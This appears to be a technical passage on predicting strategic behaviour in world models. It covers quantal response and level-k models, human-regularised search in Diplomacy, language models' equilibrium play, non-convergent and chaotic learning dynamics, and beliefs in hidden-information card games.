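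Goeree and Holt then raised the Top/Bottom player's payoff for Top and Left from 80 to 320 cents. In equilibrium, this player should still choose Top half the time, because the opponent's payoffs have not changed and only a 50:50 mix makes the opponent indifferent between Left and Right. In the experiment, 96% chose Top when the payoff was 320 cents, and 8% did when it was 44 cents.

The opponents' choices were much closer to the equilibrium prediction. With the 320-cent payoff, the equilibrium probability of Left is 12.5%, and 16% of opponents chose it. With the 44-cent payoff, the equilibrium probability is 91%, and 80% chose it.

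These small deviations are enough to undo the other half of the prediction. A player who faces Left exactly 12.5% of the time earns the same on average from Top and Bottom, and may as well mix them equally. At 16%, Top earns 84.8 cents on average and Bottom 73.6, so Top is the better choice. In a mixed equilibrium, each player has to choose in exact proportions but has no incentive to do so, and any small error in the opponent's proportions gives the player a reason to choose differently.

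The experiment also shows that knowing the players' goals helps a world model only if the model has a realistic account of how people respond to their payoffs. When the payoff rises to 320 cents, a model of the Top/Bottom player's habits and an equilibrium recomputed for the new payoff both predict that the player will choose Top 50% of the time, and both are wrong by 46 percentage points.

### Quantal response and level-k reasoning

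Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed one such account in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often, but not always:

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{\eta\, u_i(a,\, \pi_{-i})}}{\sum_{b} e^{\eta\, u_i(b,\, \pi_{-i})}}$$

Here $u_i(a, \pi_{-i})$ is player $i$'s average payoff from action $a$ against the other players' policies. The number $\eta$ sets how sharply players respond to differences in payoff. At $\eta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\eta$ grows they approach best responses. Players' beliefs are still correct, because each player responds to what the others actually do, including their mistakes.

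For matching pennies with the 320-cent payoff, let $p$ be the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. Top earns $320q - 40$ cents more than Bottom, and Left earns $40 - 80p$ cents more than Right. With two actions the formula simplifies, and the equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations at once:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(320q - 40)}} \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(40 - 80p)}}$$

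With $\eta = 0.05$, the solution is $p = 0.82$ and $q = 0.22$. If 22% choose Left, Top is worth about 30 cents more than Bottom, so 82% choose Top. If 82% choose Top, Left is worth about 26 cents less than Right, so 22% choose Left.

Level-k reasoning instead drops the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent, usually at random. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the 320-cent game, a level-1 player in the Top/Bottom role expects Left half the time and chooses Top, which pays 180 cents on average, compared with 60 for Bottom. A level-1 opponent expects 60 cents from either choice and so has no preference. At level 2, the Top/Bottom player still chooses Top, and the opponent, now expecting Top, chooses Right.

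The table compares the theories with what people did.

| Payoff for Top and Left | Choice | Nash equilibrium | Quantal response, η = 0.05 | Level 2 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | Top | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| | Left | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | Top | 50% | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| | Left | 12.5% | 22% | 0% | 16% |
| 44 cents | Top | 50% | 36% | 0% | 8% |
| | Left | 91% | 64% | 100% | 80% |

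Quantal response shifts every prediction in the right direction, but not far enough for the Top/Bottom player, since no value of $\eta$ brings Top above about 85% in the 320-cent game. Level 2 matches the majority choice wherever there is one, but a level-3 player would expect Right and switch to Bottom, so the match depends on choosing the right level. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) found that quantal response explained data from a variety of these games very well once it allowed for risk aversion.

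Every such addition is a number that researchers can adjust after seeing the data, so the fair test is whether values fitted to some games predict behaviour in others.

### A test on 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues ran that test on a large scale in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). They generated 1,208 games with two players and two actions each, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Everyone played 20 different games against changing opponents and learned no results until the end, so the data show how people approach an unfamiliar game.

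The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from a game's eight payoffs, what share of people choose each action. They then scored each theory by its completeness, the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory also achieves:

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |
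| Level, noise and beliefs about others' noise all varying | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% by definition |

Nash equilibrium scores low partly because it makes all-or-nothing forecasts when a game's only equilibrium is in pure strategies, meaning that each player chooses one action with certainty. It then predicts that 100% of people will choose the equilibrium action. If 70% do, the forecast is off by 30 percentage points even though it identified the more popular action. This is still a fault in a rollout, because the simulated players would never choose the action that 30% of people choose.

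A theory with a few fixed parameters accounts for most of what the network learned. Letting the noise vary from game to game accounts for most of the rest. Zhu and colleagues used a second network to set $\eta$ from the payoffs, then looked for the features of a game that lower it. For example, people respond less sharply when the best reply takes more steps of reasoning to find or when the options involve difficult trade-offs. An index built from these features also predicted how long people took and how unsure they felt in 500 new games, though only modestly (correlations of 0.23 and 0.24).

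The fitted values also bear on the premise that people have correct beliefs about others. The average $\eta$ was 9.28 for people's own choices but 1.09 for the choices they expected from others, so in the model people expect their opponents to be far more erratic than they are themselves.

Two limits matter when using these models in a simulator. First, Zhu and colleagues excluded every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, so the data contain no games like matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. Second, the network accepts only games with two actions per player, whereas the quantal response formula works for games of any size if one can compute the expected payoffs.

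### Why self-play failed among people in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has too many possible actions to list, let alone to calculate an average payoff for each, and the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Two allies who agree on whom to attack still have to agree on where to attack, which unit attacks and which supports. Each combination of these choices can be stable once everyone expects it.

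DORA also learned the full seven-player game by self-play, and it evidently learned its own conventions. An equal share of the score in this game is 1/7, or 14.3%. One copy of an earlier program, SearchBot, scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA, while one DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots. When DORAs from two separate training runs played each other, one copy from either run scored 3% to 8% against six from the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that different runs may reach different equilibria, so an equilibrium learned by self-play may not predict how even another run of the same method will play.

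SearchBot had done well among people because it began with human data. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built it by combining a network trained on human games with a one-turn search for an equilibrium, and it ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website. But a program that starts from human data can still play unlike people if its training then continues freely. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, measured how often each program's top-ranked order matched the one a person gave. The match rate was 29.1% for DORA and only 37.8% for a related program that started from human data.

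#### Search with a penalty for unusual play

Jacob and colleagues' remedy, piKL, adds a penalty for departing from human habits. Each player maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The anchor $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates people, and the second term grows as $\pi_i$ moves away from it. For given policies of the others, the best choice is

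$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a,\, \pi_{-i})/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth one point more. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of A fall from 9 to $9/e \approx 3.3$, so A still has a probability of 77%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B is chosen almost always. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula is quantal response with $\eta = 1/\lambda$, so piKL can be seen as quantal response that also accounts for which mistakes people tend to make.

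On each turn of Diplomacy the program works as follows:

1. The imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player.
2. A second network, trained on human games, estimates the value of the boards that result from combinations of these actions.
3. An iterative algorithm adjusts all seven policies until each does well against the others, counting the penalty.
4. The program draws its own action from the resulting policy.

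With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program built by Jacob and colleagues matched the imitation network's accuracy in predicting human orders, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network in games against six copies of it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted human orders better than search without a penalty did, and scored slightly higher. In chess and Go, a related form of search predicted human moves better than imitation alone, because people plan ahead and imitation misses some of the moves that planning produces. For chess players rated around 1900, search raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3%.

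Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses piKL during self-play as well. It models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses its own moves with a very small $\lambda$. It therefore forecasts human-like play from others and makes a nearly optimal response to that forecast.

In a tournament of 200 anonymous games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A program trained as a best response to plain imitation scored 23% and ranked sixth, while DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were about 4 points, so DORA did worse than the other programs, but the order at the top is uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three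 experts to judge the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose one of the Diplodocus programs as the ally they would most like to have.

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, applied this approach to the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It used piKL to predict the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, and a language model to write messages that fitted its own planned moves. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

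These results support using human-regularised search to choose moves for simulated people, but the method needs a large record of human play as its anchor. No such record exists for a new game or for rules that have just changed.

### Do language models play the equilibrium?

Language models increasingly act for people in markets and negotiations, so a simulator may have to forecast the models' behaviour too. Nash equilibrium could forecast their behaviour more accurately than it forecasts people's, because the models can calculate, their training data includes game theory, and many copies of one model may face each other.

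The evidence up to 2026 is mixed. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews experiments in which widely used models often depart from equilibrium and rely on brittle rules of thumb. Larger models and models prompted to reason tend to do better, but small changes in prompt wording can markedly change a model's choices in both single and repeated games. A game's equilibria depend only on its payoffs, so if a game has one equilibrium and two descriptions of it produce different play, the equilibrium forecast must be wrong for at least one of them.

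Kang then asks whether a better decision procedure is enough, without further training. The experiments use Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games that include the prisoner's dilemma and a marketing contest. Copies of the model play each other under one of three procedures:

- the model simply chooses;
- it predicts the opponent's next action and replies to that;
- it guesses the opponent's whole strategy from the history, drawing guesses in proportion to their plausibility, and picks the plan that does best against the guess over the rounds to come.

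The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between the last two. Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, so a player who looks only one round ahead should defect, and mutual defection is the single-round equilibrium. When the game continues, cooperation can also be an equilibrium because a defector loses the other player's later cooperation, but only a player who considers future rounds has a reason to keep cooperating. Kang's theory predicts that one-step prediction will often reach single-round equilibria but generally fail to sustain the richer equilibria of the repeated game, while the procedure with whole strategies will sustain them. Kang reports that the simulations confirm this.

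A forecaster would therefore need to know the payoffs, which model is playing and how its developer has set it up. The tests also favour equilibrium in one respect, because all the players are copies of one model using the same procedure, whereas a market would contain different models with different instructions. Kang's convergence proof, part of a literature on players who learn about one another by Bayes' rule, also excludes games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a single move with certainty.

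Weak play by language models is a separate reason for caution about equilibrium forecasts. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write a program that simulated each game, then chose moves by searching in that simulator. In nine of ten games, this did at least as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves directly. Newer models are stronger, but better play would not remove every difference between their behaviour and equilibrium. Equilibrium also assumes correct beliefs, and GPT-5.4 failed mainly on that assumption in the hide-and-seek experiments of Xie and colleagues, since it replied well once it was told what the opponent believed.

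## How strategies move while players learn

Players in a Nash equilibrium have no reason to change their policies on their own, but the definition does not describe how they would reach it or what they do before then. When people or programs meet many times, their policies change from one round to the next, and a rollout has to model those changes. Besides the game's rules and the players' current policies, it needs a learning rule for each player, which turns the player's current policy and the round's results into a policy for the next round. Applying the learning rules repeatedly gives the learning dynamics, the path that the policies follow.

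Several standard learning rules fail to reach equilibrium even in rock-paper-scissors, and in some games every rule in a very broad class fails to do so. Economists therefore cannot always defend equilibrium forecasts, as they often do, by arguing that players will eventually reach equilibrium.

### Two learning rules

The replicator equation comes from biology, where it describes how the shares of competing types change in a population. Applied to a player who chooses action $i$ with probability $x_i$, it is

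$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big[v_i - \sum_j x_j v_j\Big]$$

Here $v_i$ is the average payoff of action $i$ against the other players' current policies, and the sum is the player's overall average payoff. Actions that do better than this overall average become more frequent. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) uses the equation as a model of reinforcement learning with very small steps.

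Multiplicative weights is the version for separate rounds:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_i(t)\, e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\, e^{\eta v_j}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far one round shifts the policy. Both rules assume that a player finds out what every action would have earned, including the ones it didn't take.

### Circling the equilibrium

In this example, two players play rock-paper-scissors with paper doubled, both starting from uniform play, with $\eta = 0.5$. The game is symmetric, so their policies stay identical and one set of numbers describes both.

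Against uniform play, rock earns −1/3, paper 0 and scissors +1/3. The first update multiplies the three probabilities by 0.85, 1 and 1.18 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 28% rock, 33% paper and 39% scissors. Against that mixture, rock earns −0.27, paper −0.22 and scissors 0.38, so the second update gives 24%, 29% and 47%. The third gives 22% rock, 23% paper and 55% scissors.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply, and what it earns |
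|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | scissors, 0.33 |
| 1 | 28% | 33% | 39% | scissors, 0.38 |
| 2 | 24% | 29% | 47% | scissors, 0.34 |
| 3 | 22% | 23% | 55% | scissors, 0.24 |
| 5 | 26% | 11% | 63% | rock, 0.40 |
| 8 | 48% | 5% | 47% | rock, 0.38 |
| 12 | 71% | 12% | 17% | paper, 1.09 |
| 16 | 24% | 62% | 14% | scissors, 1.01 |

As scissors becomes common, rock does better, so players shift to rock. Paper then does better, and after it scissors again. The policies circle the equilibrium of 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors while moving away from it, with a NashConv of 0.67 at the start and 2.0 after 16 updates. The average of all 17 policies, including the uniform start, is closer to equilibrium, at 43% rock, 21% paper and 36% scissors, with a NashConv of 0.26.

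The replicator equation, with its infinitely small steps, shows why the path never arrives. Identical players earn 0 on average in this game, so the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate equal to that action's payoff. Writing $r$, $p$ and $s$ for the three probabilities,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(r^2 p\, s^2) = 2(s-2p) + (2r-2s) + 2(2p-r) = 0$$

So $r^2ps^2$ never changes. It equals 1/243, or about 0.0041, at uniform play and about 0.0051 at the equilibrium, which means a path through uniform play can't reach the equilibrium. The path follows a closed curve instead, on which rock and scissors each vary between 26% and 55% and paper varies between 10% and 33%.

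$r^2ps^2$ stays constant exactly when the distance from the equilibrium $x^*$ does, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x^* \,\|\, x)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that piKL uses as its penalty. With separate rounds, the divergence grows a little at every update, so the strategies spiral outward. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not reverse it.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability. Their theorem covers a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and picks the policy with the highest total minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. With one choice of penalty this becomes the replicator equation. The proof has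 three steps:

1. Describe the players by the differences between their running totals. A player's totals change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's policy, and because of this a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. It can't shrink to a point.
2. A distance like the one above stays constant, because whatever one player gains the other loses. This keeps the differences within bounds.
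3. A theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890 says that motion which preserves volume and stays bounded returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point, infinitely often.

If some actions are not used in any equilibrium, players gradually stop choosing them and usually keep cycling among the rest. The policies can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player in it chooses one action with certainty.

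People's strategies also cycle. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) paired laboratory subjects at random for many rounds and found persistent cycles in the population's mix of moves, although equilibrium predicts none.

### Chaos in a children's game

A cycle is easy to forecast once someone has observed it. Sato and colleagues removed this predictability with one small change to rock-paper-scissors. In their version, one player gains $\varepsilon$ from a tie and the other loses $\varepsilon$. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is still uniform play.

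With $\varepsilon = 0$, the simulated learners followed regular orbits. Of the five starting points tested for how fast nearby paths separate, three gave chaotic paths at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and four did at 0.5. From the most chaotic start at 0.25, a small error grows by a factor of $e$ about every 20 units of time, or tenfold about every 47. Measuring the players' starting policies ten times as precisely would therefore extend a forecast by only about 47 units. Chaotic and regular starting points also lie arbitrarily close together, so a forecaster with a rough estimate of the policies cannot tell which kind of path to expect.

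When two players have three moves each, their learning can be chaotic only if the players differ. Identical learners share a strategy that moves in a plane, where paths cannot cross, so the most complex thing it can do is cycle. Tracking two different learners takes four dimensions, which makes chaos possible.

Learning is probably less likely to settle in games with more players. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with random payoffs and very many actions, and found that the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. According to *Coupled Replicator Equations*, the distance is no longer conserved when learners gradually forget old payoffs, and their paths can end in fixed cycles, irregular bursts or another form of chaos.

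Without running a simulation, a modeller can get some warning that players' strategies may not converge. The modeller starts from one move, finds the opponent's best reply, then the best reply to that, and so on. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which loops in this chain predicted that six learning rules would fail to converge. In the game with paper doubled, the chain runs from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

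### Could a better rule always reach equilibrium?

The failures so far are of particular learning rules, so a better rule might still succeed in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs, and this missing information is the obstacle. Most familiar learning rules are uncoupled, since people can often see what their rivals do without knowing what their rivals want.

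In one of their proofs, three players in a ring each have two options, and each wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each option with probability 1/2. They then assume that some uncoupled rule always reaches equilibrium.

1. A slight change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$, with $y$ close to 1/2. At this point player 1 must stay put, because it is the equilibrium of the changed game.
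2. Player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs and so cannot tell which of the two games is being played. Player 1 must therefore also stay put at $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$ in the original game, where that point is not an equilibrium.
3. In the original game, then, a small nudge to player 1's strategy alone causes no correction by player 1. By the same argument, neither of the other players corrects a nudge to their own strategy.
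4. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has zeros down its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to zero, whereas an equilibrium that pulls nearby strategies back needs every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

The theorem does not rule out convergence in special families of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's, and some uncoupled rules converge. Players who recall the last two rounds and experiment at random can reach a pure-strategy equilibrium wherever one exists, according to later results reviewed in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026). Players who recall only one round cannot always do so. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that rules with extra internal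 variables can reach mixed equilibria that the ordinary replicator equation circles without reaching.

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction on information. They let players know everything and follow any continuous rule that keeps them at an equilibrium once they reach it. Even so, in some games no such rule converges.

Their example has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop inside the four-dimensional space of strategies. They count a rule as convergent only if some quantity falls steadily along every path until the path reaches the equilibria. Such a rule would carry the whole space into a thin ring around the loop within a finite time. Because the space of strategies is solid, a film can stretch across the loop without leaving the space. The rule would carry this film into the ring while its edge stayed on the loop, since equilibria don't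 move. But a film inside the ring can't span the hole in the middle, so no such rule can exist.

Milionis and colleagues use a demanding definition of convergence. They discuss a rule under which every path ends at an equilibrium, but it fails their test because tiny disturbances could carry the players along a loop of equilibria and back to where they began. The theorem therefore rules out convergence that survives small disturbances, which is weaker than showing that some players never reach an equilibrium. It is still the relevant claim for a forecaster, since real players are always slightly disturbed.

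A loop of equilibria is also a rare coincidence. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that leads players to an equilibrium, but it does so by computing the equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. The computation takes exponential time unless P = PPAD, which they consider unlikely. Even if players only need to get near an equilibrium, the impossibility still holds for a whole range of games around the original one, provided that the rule doesn't move players who are already at an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, "near" can mean within about 0.09 of the best possible payoff. These results don't apply to rules that use chance. Players who jump to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

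### What stays predictable

A player can do well on average even when strategies never settle. Regret measures this as the average amount by which the player would have done better by playing the single best action throughout. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that under the continuous rules above, regret has an upper bound that falls in proportion to $1/t$, whatever the other players do. For a replicator learner who starts from uniform play over three actions, the bound is $\log 3 / t$, or about 0.011 after 100 units of time. When play happens in separate rounds, the learning rate has to shrink over time for regret to vanish.

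If no player has any regret, the record of joint actions forms a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $P$ over joint actions such that, for every player $i$ and every single action $b$,

$$\sum_a P(a)\, u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a P(a)\, u_i(b, a_{-i})$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to one action before the joint action is drawn. Suppose a couple who want to spend the evening together toss a coin each week and both go to the opera or both go to the football, depending on the result. If one of them committed to the opera every week, that person would be alone half the time, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because that would require the two to choose independently.

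In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player has regret, because player 1 has then earned at least the value of the game and player 2 has conceded at most that value. The NashConv of the average policies equals the sum of the two players' regrets, so for the replicator learners it is at most 0.022 after 100 units of time.

In other games the guarantee is much weaker. The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues mention an example in which players choose only actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. A forecast that allows such play rules out very little. Learning does not guarantee good average payoffs either. Chaotic learners in Sato's game earn the equilibrium payoff on average, but *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes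 learners with largely shared interests and a fixed step size whose chaotic behaviour leaves them worse off on average than at equilibrium.

Some researchers have therefore proposed forecasting a set of policies rather than a single point. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, suggest the set of policies to which the players can keep returning. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as chain recurrent if the learning rule, helped by a few nudges, leads back to it no matter how small the nudges must be. The paper compares the nudges to an adversary manipulating a computer's rounding errors. Every learning rule ends up in its chain recurrent set, whereas it may never reach a Nash equilibrium. In the game with paper doubled, however, the set contains nearly every mixture, because the cycles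 pass through nearly all of them.

*α-Rank* estimates how much time evolving populations spend at each combination of strategies, which a list of Nash equilibria does not show. In the couple's game, it estimates that they spend half their time at each shared venue and almost none at the mismatches.

### Changing the game so that learning settles

Someone who trains a program by self-play wants its final policy to be good. Averaging would do in theory, but Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that the average of many neural networks is hard to compute. Their solution, now known as Regularized Nash Dynamics, makes the last policy converge by changing the rewards:

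$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)} + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\mu_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

Each player's reward now includes a penalty for choosing an action more often than a reference policy $\mu$ does. The opponent's penalty is added to the player's reward, so the game stays zero-sum. The distance that used to remain constant shrinks at a rate of at least $\alpha$ times the remaining divergence, and the players spiral inwards.

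They arrive at the equilibrium of the altered game, which differs from the original one. Perolat and colleagues therefore make the solution the new reference policy and start again. Each repetition brings the solution closer to the true equilibrium. In the game with paper doubled and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first two repetitions give:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
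| Solution of the first altered game | 33.4% | 22.7% | 43.9% | 0.24 |
| Solution of the second | 38.1% | 18.6% | 43.3% | 0.12 |
| True equilibrium | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |

DeepMind later used the method in DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by self-play and reached the level of expert human players in 2022. In Stratego, each side hides the identity of its pieces from the other.

Magnetic Mirror Descent puts the same kind of pull into the update and leaves the rewards alone. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, give the rule as

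$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big[\pi_t\, \rho^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

where $q_t$ holds the current value of each action and $\rho$ is a fixed policy, the "magnet". With $\alpha = 0$ this is multiplicative weights. With a uniform magnet and small enough steps, the policies converge exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium.

A weaker magnet makes the result more accurate but slows the guaranteed rate of learning. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the policies in the game with paper doubled stop at the second row of the table. At $\alpha = 0.1$ they stop at 38.6%, 20.1% and 41.3%, where NashConv is only 0.03. But the proof of convergence requires a step size $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff, here 2. With the largest step allowed, the guaranteed progress per update is about 24 times slower at $\alpha = 0.1$ than at 0.5. Sokota and colleagues report that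 in small card and board games the method was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker.

Both methods help a developer who controls all the players, but they are of little use for forecasting a market or a football league, where the forecaster cannot choose how the participants learn.

### Players who anticipate each other's learning

A rival can exploit a learner who moves in regular cycles. In the first table, the players choose rock 71% of the time after 12 updates, and a rival who predicted this could have played paper and scored 1.09 points a round. Sato and colleagues conclude that learners who cycle regularly are too crude to represent people. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated players will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, because in both cases extrapolating from past play no longer helps a rival.

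Anticipation can go further than prediction, since a player's moves also affect what the opponent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this into a learning rule in 2018 under the name LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if the opponent stood still. A LOLA learner assumes that the opponent is about to take a step of size $\beta$ uphill, and increases

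$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

The opponent's step depends on the learner's parameters $\theta_1$, so the learner's gradient includes its effect on that step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners end up defecting, while two LOLA learners tend to discover tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. LOLA uses the opponent's reward function, so it isn't uncoupled and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't apply.

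Later methods did not use a formula for the opponent's learning step. Model-free opponent shaping, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game. Each move in the long game is a policy for the next episode, and the score is the total reward over all episodes. Standard reinforcement learning can then learn by trial and error how to steer the opponent.

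Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) object in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that methods of this type often tacitly assume that the other agents are not using such methods themselves. The formula above assumes that the opponent takes a plain uphill step, so the forecast is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. Replacing that step with a LOLA step only moves the error up a level, because a LOLA learner treats its own opponent as an ordinary learner.

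The choice of learning rule is itself strategic. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) ask how much a player can gain by abandoning a learning rule while the opponent keeps to it. They examine regret matching and fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. For both rules, the ratio between what a player earns by abandoning the rule and what a player earns by keeping to it has no upper bound. Bajaj and colleagues fix both rules by adding a threat that a player who detects a deviation will switch permanently to holding down the other's payoff. The threat works only if the players can observe each other's actions and payoffs.

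### Forecasting paths and forecasting frequencies

A world model that simulates learners has to carry forward each player's learning rate and whatever the player remembers, such as the running totals, along with the state of the game and the current policies. Two opponents may both choose scissors 47% of the time today, even though one has just discovered scissors and is playing it more often while the other is giving it up. A model whose input is only the last few seconds of play, like the live version of MIRA, cannot tell them apart.

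Even with the right rule, a model's predictions will eventually diverge from a chaotic path, and more data delays this only slightly. In zero-sum games between learners with vanishing regret, the long-run averages are still predictable. A fair test of such a model therefore compares how often outcomes occur over many rounds of simulated and real play, just as a climate model is judged on average rainfall rather than one day's weather. If the simulated and real players follow the same cycle but are half a cycle apart, a round-by-round comparison would make a good model look useless.

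The frequencies should cover joint actions as well as each player's own actions. In the 17 rounds of the first table, both players shift towards the same moves at the same time and tie with an average probability of 45%. Two players who drew independently from the average policy of 43%, 21% and 36% would tie only 36% of the time. A simulator that gave each player their average policy would therefore match how often each plays rock but predict too few ties.

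## Modelling games with hidden information

In rock-paper-scissors, players hide only their next move, which they reveal almost immediately. In poker, a player's cards stay hidden through several rounds of betting, and every bet gives the opponent some evidence about them. A world model of a game like poker has to track what each player knows as well as the actual state of the game, and planning with it requires a probability for each possible hidden state.

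### A card game with four deals

Two players, the bettor and the caller, each put two chips into a pot. Each draws one card from their own pile of one king and one queen. The bettor either checks or bets a third chip. After a bet, the caller can fold and lose two chips, or call by adding a third chip. After a check or a call, both players show their cards. A king beats a queen, and equal cards split the pot.

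A caller who holds a queen and faces a bet does not know whether the bettor has a king or a queen. The caller's information set (the histories the caller cannot tell apart) therefore contains two histories. The public state contains four histories, one for each possible deal, because everybody has seen the bet but neither card is public.

In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has just looked at their two private cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. The public state contains about 1.6 million deals (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). The classical game tree marks information sets, but *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* points out that it has no notion of public information, so a modeller has to add it.

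### Beliefs depend on strategy

An information set lists what is possible without giving any probabilities. For a history $h$ in player $i$'s information set, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h \mid \tau_i) \propto c(h)\, \pi_{-i}(h)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the player's own record, $c(h)$ is the probability of the card deals and other chance events in $h$, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the other players take the actions in $h$. The player's own action probabilities cancel, because they are the same for every history in the information set. The rules supply $c(h)$, but only a model of the other players can supply $\pi_{-i}(h)$.

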